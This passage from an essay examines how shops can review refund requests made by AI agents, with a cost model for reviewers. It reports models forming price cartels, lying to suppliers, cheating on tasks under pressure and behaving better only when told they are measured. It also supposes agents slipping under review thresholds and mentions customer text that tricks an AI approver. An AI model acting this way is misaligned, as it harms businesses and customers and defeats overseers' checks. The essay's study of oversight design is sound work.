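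Requiring two AI agents to agree raises a different issue, because both may be lenient in the same way. The agents Seymour Cash and the shopkeeper talked in a private channel, sometimes all night, about "eternal transcendence". Horten's pairs of officials agreed more often when they could chat, but Anthropic's log shows that the two agents shared the same leniency, not that they planned to cheat the company.

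Clearer evidence of agents cooperating to break the rules comes from Andon Labs' simulations, in which several agents run competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in another set of simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in four. These agents were rivals that each profited from higher prices, whereas an approving agent with no score to improve may have no such reason to cooperate.

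The differences between versions matter for a shop that uses an agent as approver, because an update could change the agent's behavior even if the shop's rules stay the same. Using another company's model as the approver might reduce the shared blind spots that Anthropic saw, but the two models' training data may overlap, so the shop would have to test for shared errors.

### An agent has no job to lose

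For the cashier in the earlier example, a false refund stopped being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passed about 2%. For a gain *g* and a loss *L*, that threshold is

*g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the requester has nothing to lose, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%. No realistic check would deter such a requester, so the approval step could only catch bad requests after they are made.

That can change its value a great deal. Suppose cashiers would make 100 false refunds a month if nobody checked. Fear of being caught prevents a fraction *d* of them, and the approver catches a fraction *c* of the rest, so the number paid is

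100(1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)

With *d* at 80% and *c* at 10%, the shop pays 18. If the requester feels no fear, *d* is zero and the shop pays 90, five times as many, even though the approver is just as careful. To get back to 18, the approver would have to catch 82% of the false refunds.

An agent is unlikely to make the same 100 requests, though, because it doesn't keep the money. Most of its bad requests will come from mistakes or customers' lies, which the fear of dismissal never prevented. The lost deterrence therefore matters most when the agent has something that works like a motive, such as instructions to keep satisfaction scores high or finish each chat quickly. The prospect of a reviewer checking the delivery record can still deter customers and the staff who write the agent's instructions.

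The evidence on whether models respond to threats is mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether ideas from criminology predict when AI models cheat on tasks. A threat to shut the model down had no effect. Repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated. The paper suggests that a model may take an explicit threat as a sign that it is being tested, and it calls this part of the work exploratory. If the finding holds for refunds, a reviewer should tell the agent what was wrong with a request without scolding it.

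Other tests suggest that some models do respond to the chance of being caught. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that when this model declined to act unethically, it seemed to be avoiding bad consequences. In one case it reasoned that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but would not commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect each act.

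The most direct measurement compared runs of a coding task with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The newest of these models behaved much better when it had a sign that someone was measuring it, even though it had no job to lose. A business might therefore get some deterrence back by telling its agent that people check its refund requests. But the sign was a line about a benchmark, and a notice about refunds may not have the same effect. Such a model might also behave well only where it expects a check. If its instructions say that people review refunds above $50, it might request improper refunds of $49. Unannounced checks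 at every amount would be safer.

### Correcting every copy at once

Instead of dismissing an agent, a firm can change it directly. A new instruction reaches every copy of the agent the same day, while dismissing one cashier affects other staff only through the example it sets. Anthropic reports that better prompts reduced its AI shopkeeper's unwise discounts, whereas an employee's argument in a chat had changed its behaviour for only a few days. Reviewers' refusals are therefore most useful when somebody collects them, finds the pattern and changes the instructions. If many refused requests concern parcels the courier had marked as delivered, the firm can require the agent to check the delivery record before it asks for a refund.

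A firm can also restrict what the agent may do. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent no access to a payment system for buying stock, so the agent always had to ask a person before making a purchase. For refunds, a fixed limit on the amount would stop the worst errors without anyone having to notice them. A block on an order's total value would have done the same at Citigroup's London desk.

A shop can also replace the agent, but the new one may have different faults. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the cartels that its predecessor had joined but still lied to suppliers. The shop would also lose what its approvers had learned about the old agent's habits, and Qian and colleagues found that it was valuable for approvers to have known loan officers for a long time. Retraining the model is usually up to the developer, because most shops rent the model and control only its instructions, tools and limits.

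These remedies give good reason to think that an agent's behaviour can improve faster than a workforce's. They don't fully replace deterrence, because a firm can correct only the errors that somebody detects. A cashier's fear of being caught also prevents false refunds that no approver would have spotted. An agent would keep requesting those refunds until some other check, such as an audit against delivery records, found them.

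### Current guidance and law

Companies are now advised to have people review fewer agent actions, but more carefully. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends letting agents read data freely, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to riskier actions, including financial transactions. Fixed rules should decide which actions are risky, because a customer's text could trick a language model that reads the same messages as the agent into calling a request harmless.

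Reviewers should also see the data behind a request and its likely consequences, and the log should record who decided, when and why. That would add the reason for the decision, which is missing from till logs that record only a manager's PIN and the time. If nobody answers in time, the usual advice is to block the action. That suits deleting a database better than a $40 refund, where blocking leaves an honest customer without money the shop owes.

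Amazon's tools can ask either the person using the application or a separate reviewer to approve an action. AWS advises user confirmation for cases where the user is also the right approver. In a customer-service chat, the user is the customer, so a developer who chose user confirmation would be asking customers to approve their own refunds.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and how well they catch planted errors. Few firms publish such figures for refunds, so it is hard to know how many follow any of this advice.

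The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a second approval in a much narrower case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

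The word "separately" is important in that rule because two officers who look at one screen and agree may share the same mistake. Under the same article, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include refunds for ordinary purchases, so this rule doesn't require a shop to have anyone approve its agent's requests.

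### A thousand requests and two reviewers

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 refund requests a day to two reviewers, who each review for six hours. They could read the agent's summary of every request, with 43 seconds for each, or check fewer requests against the order and delivery records. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- Each request is for $40, and 90 of the 1,000 (9%) are for money that the shop does not owe.
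- In nine of those 90, the summary itself gives the problem away, for example because the refund exceeds the price. The other 81 read just like genuine requests.
- Searching the order record takes 90 seconds and the delivery record another 90, so the two reviewers can check 240 requests a day.
- The records expose half of the bad requests that reviewers check.
- Reviewers who check records wrongly refuse 2% of honest customers, and each refusal costs the shop $100 in future profit. Those who read only summaries refuse no honest customers.
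- Reviewers cost $20 an hour, or $240 a day, and the system pays every request that they don't refuse.

If the reviewers read summaries, they might catch 90% of the nine visible problems when alert and about 14% when habituated, the rate at which testers refused the planted commands. If they check records, a random choice of 240 requests would include about 22 of the bad ones. Using rules to pick out suspicious requests, such as a third claim in a month or a "missing" parcel with a delivery signature, might raise that to 54.

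| | Bad refunds stopped | Money saved | Honest customers refused | Result per day compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all summaries, alert | 8 | $324 | 0 | +$84 |
| Read all summaries, habituated | 1 | $50 | 0 | −$190 |
| Check 240 at random | 11 | $432 | 4 | −$245 |
| Check 240 chosen by rules | 27 | $1,080 | 4 | +$468 |

Checking records stops more bad refunds than reading summaries, but it pays only if the reviewers look at the right requests. If the 240 contain a share *x* of all the bad requests, the daily result in dollars is

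1,980*x* − 720

The rules therefore have to pick out at least 36% of the bad requests to do better than no review, and about 41% to do better than two alert readers. Choosing requests at random would pick out 24% of the bad ones.

Wrongful refusals cause much of the loss. If reviewers asked the customer a question before refusing a claim they doubted, and this prevented every wrongful refusal, random checking would gain $192 a day instead of losing $245, and the rules would gain $840.

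Even with better screens, checking every request could lose money. Suppose software put the right records beside each request, so that reviewers could check all 1,000 in the 43 seconds available for each. They would stop 45 bad refunds, saving $1,800, but refuse about 18 honest customers, at a cost of $1,820. After wages, the shop would lose $260 a day. Checking everything would break even if wrongful refusals fell to 1.7%.

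Fraudsters would in time learn which claims the rules pick out, so the reviewers could check 200 requests selected by the rules each day and 40 chosen at random from the rest. If the 200 still contained half of the bad requests, the shop would stop about 24 a day instead of 27 and refuse slightly more honest customers, at a total cost of roughly $150 a day. Over 30 days the random checks would find about 34 bad requests that the rules had missed, and a rise in that number would be a sign that the rules no longer worked.

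None of this covers the claims the agent itself refused. If it refuses another 100 customers a day and 30 of them were entitled to a refund, the shop loses $3,000 in future profit, nearly as much as the $3,600 at stake in the 90 bad requests. Checking ten refused claims a day would take a reviewer half an hour and would include about three of the wrongly refused customers.
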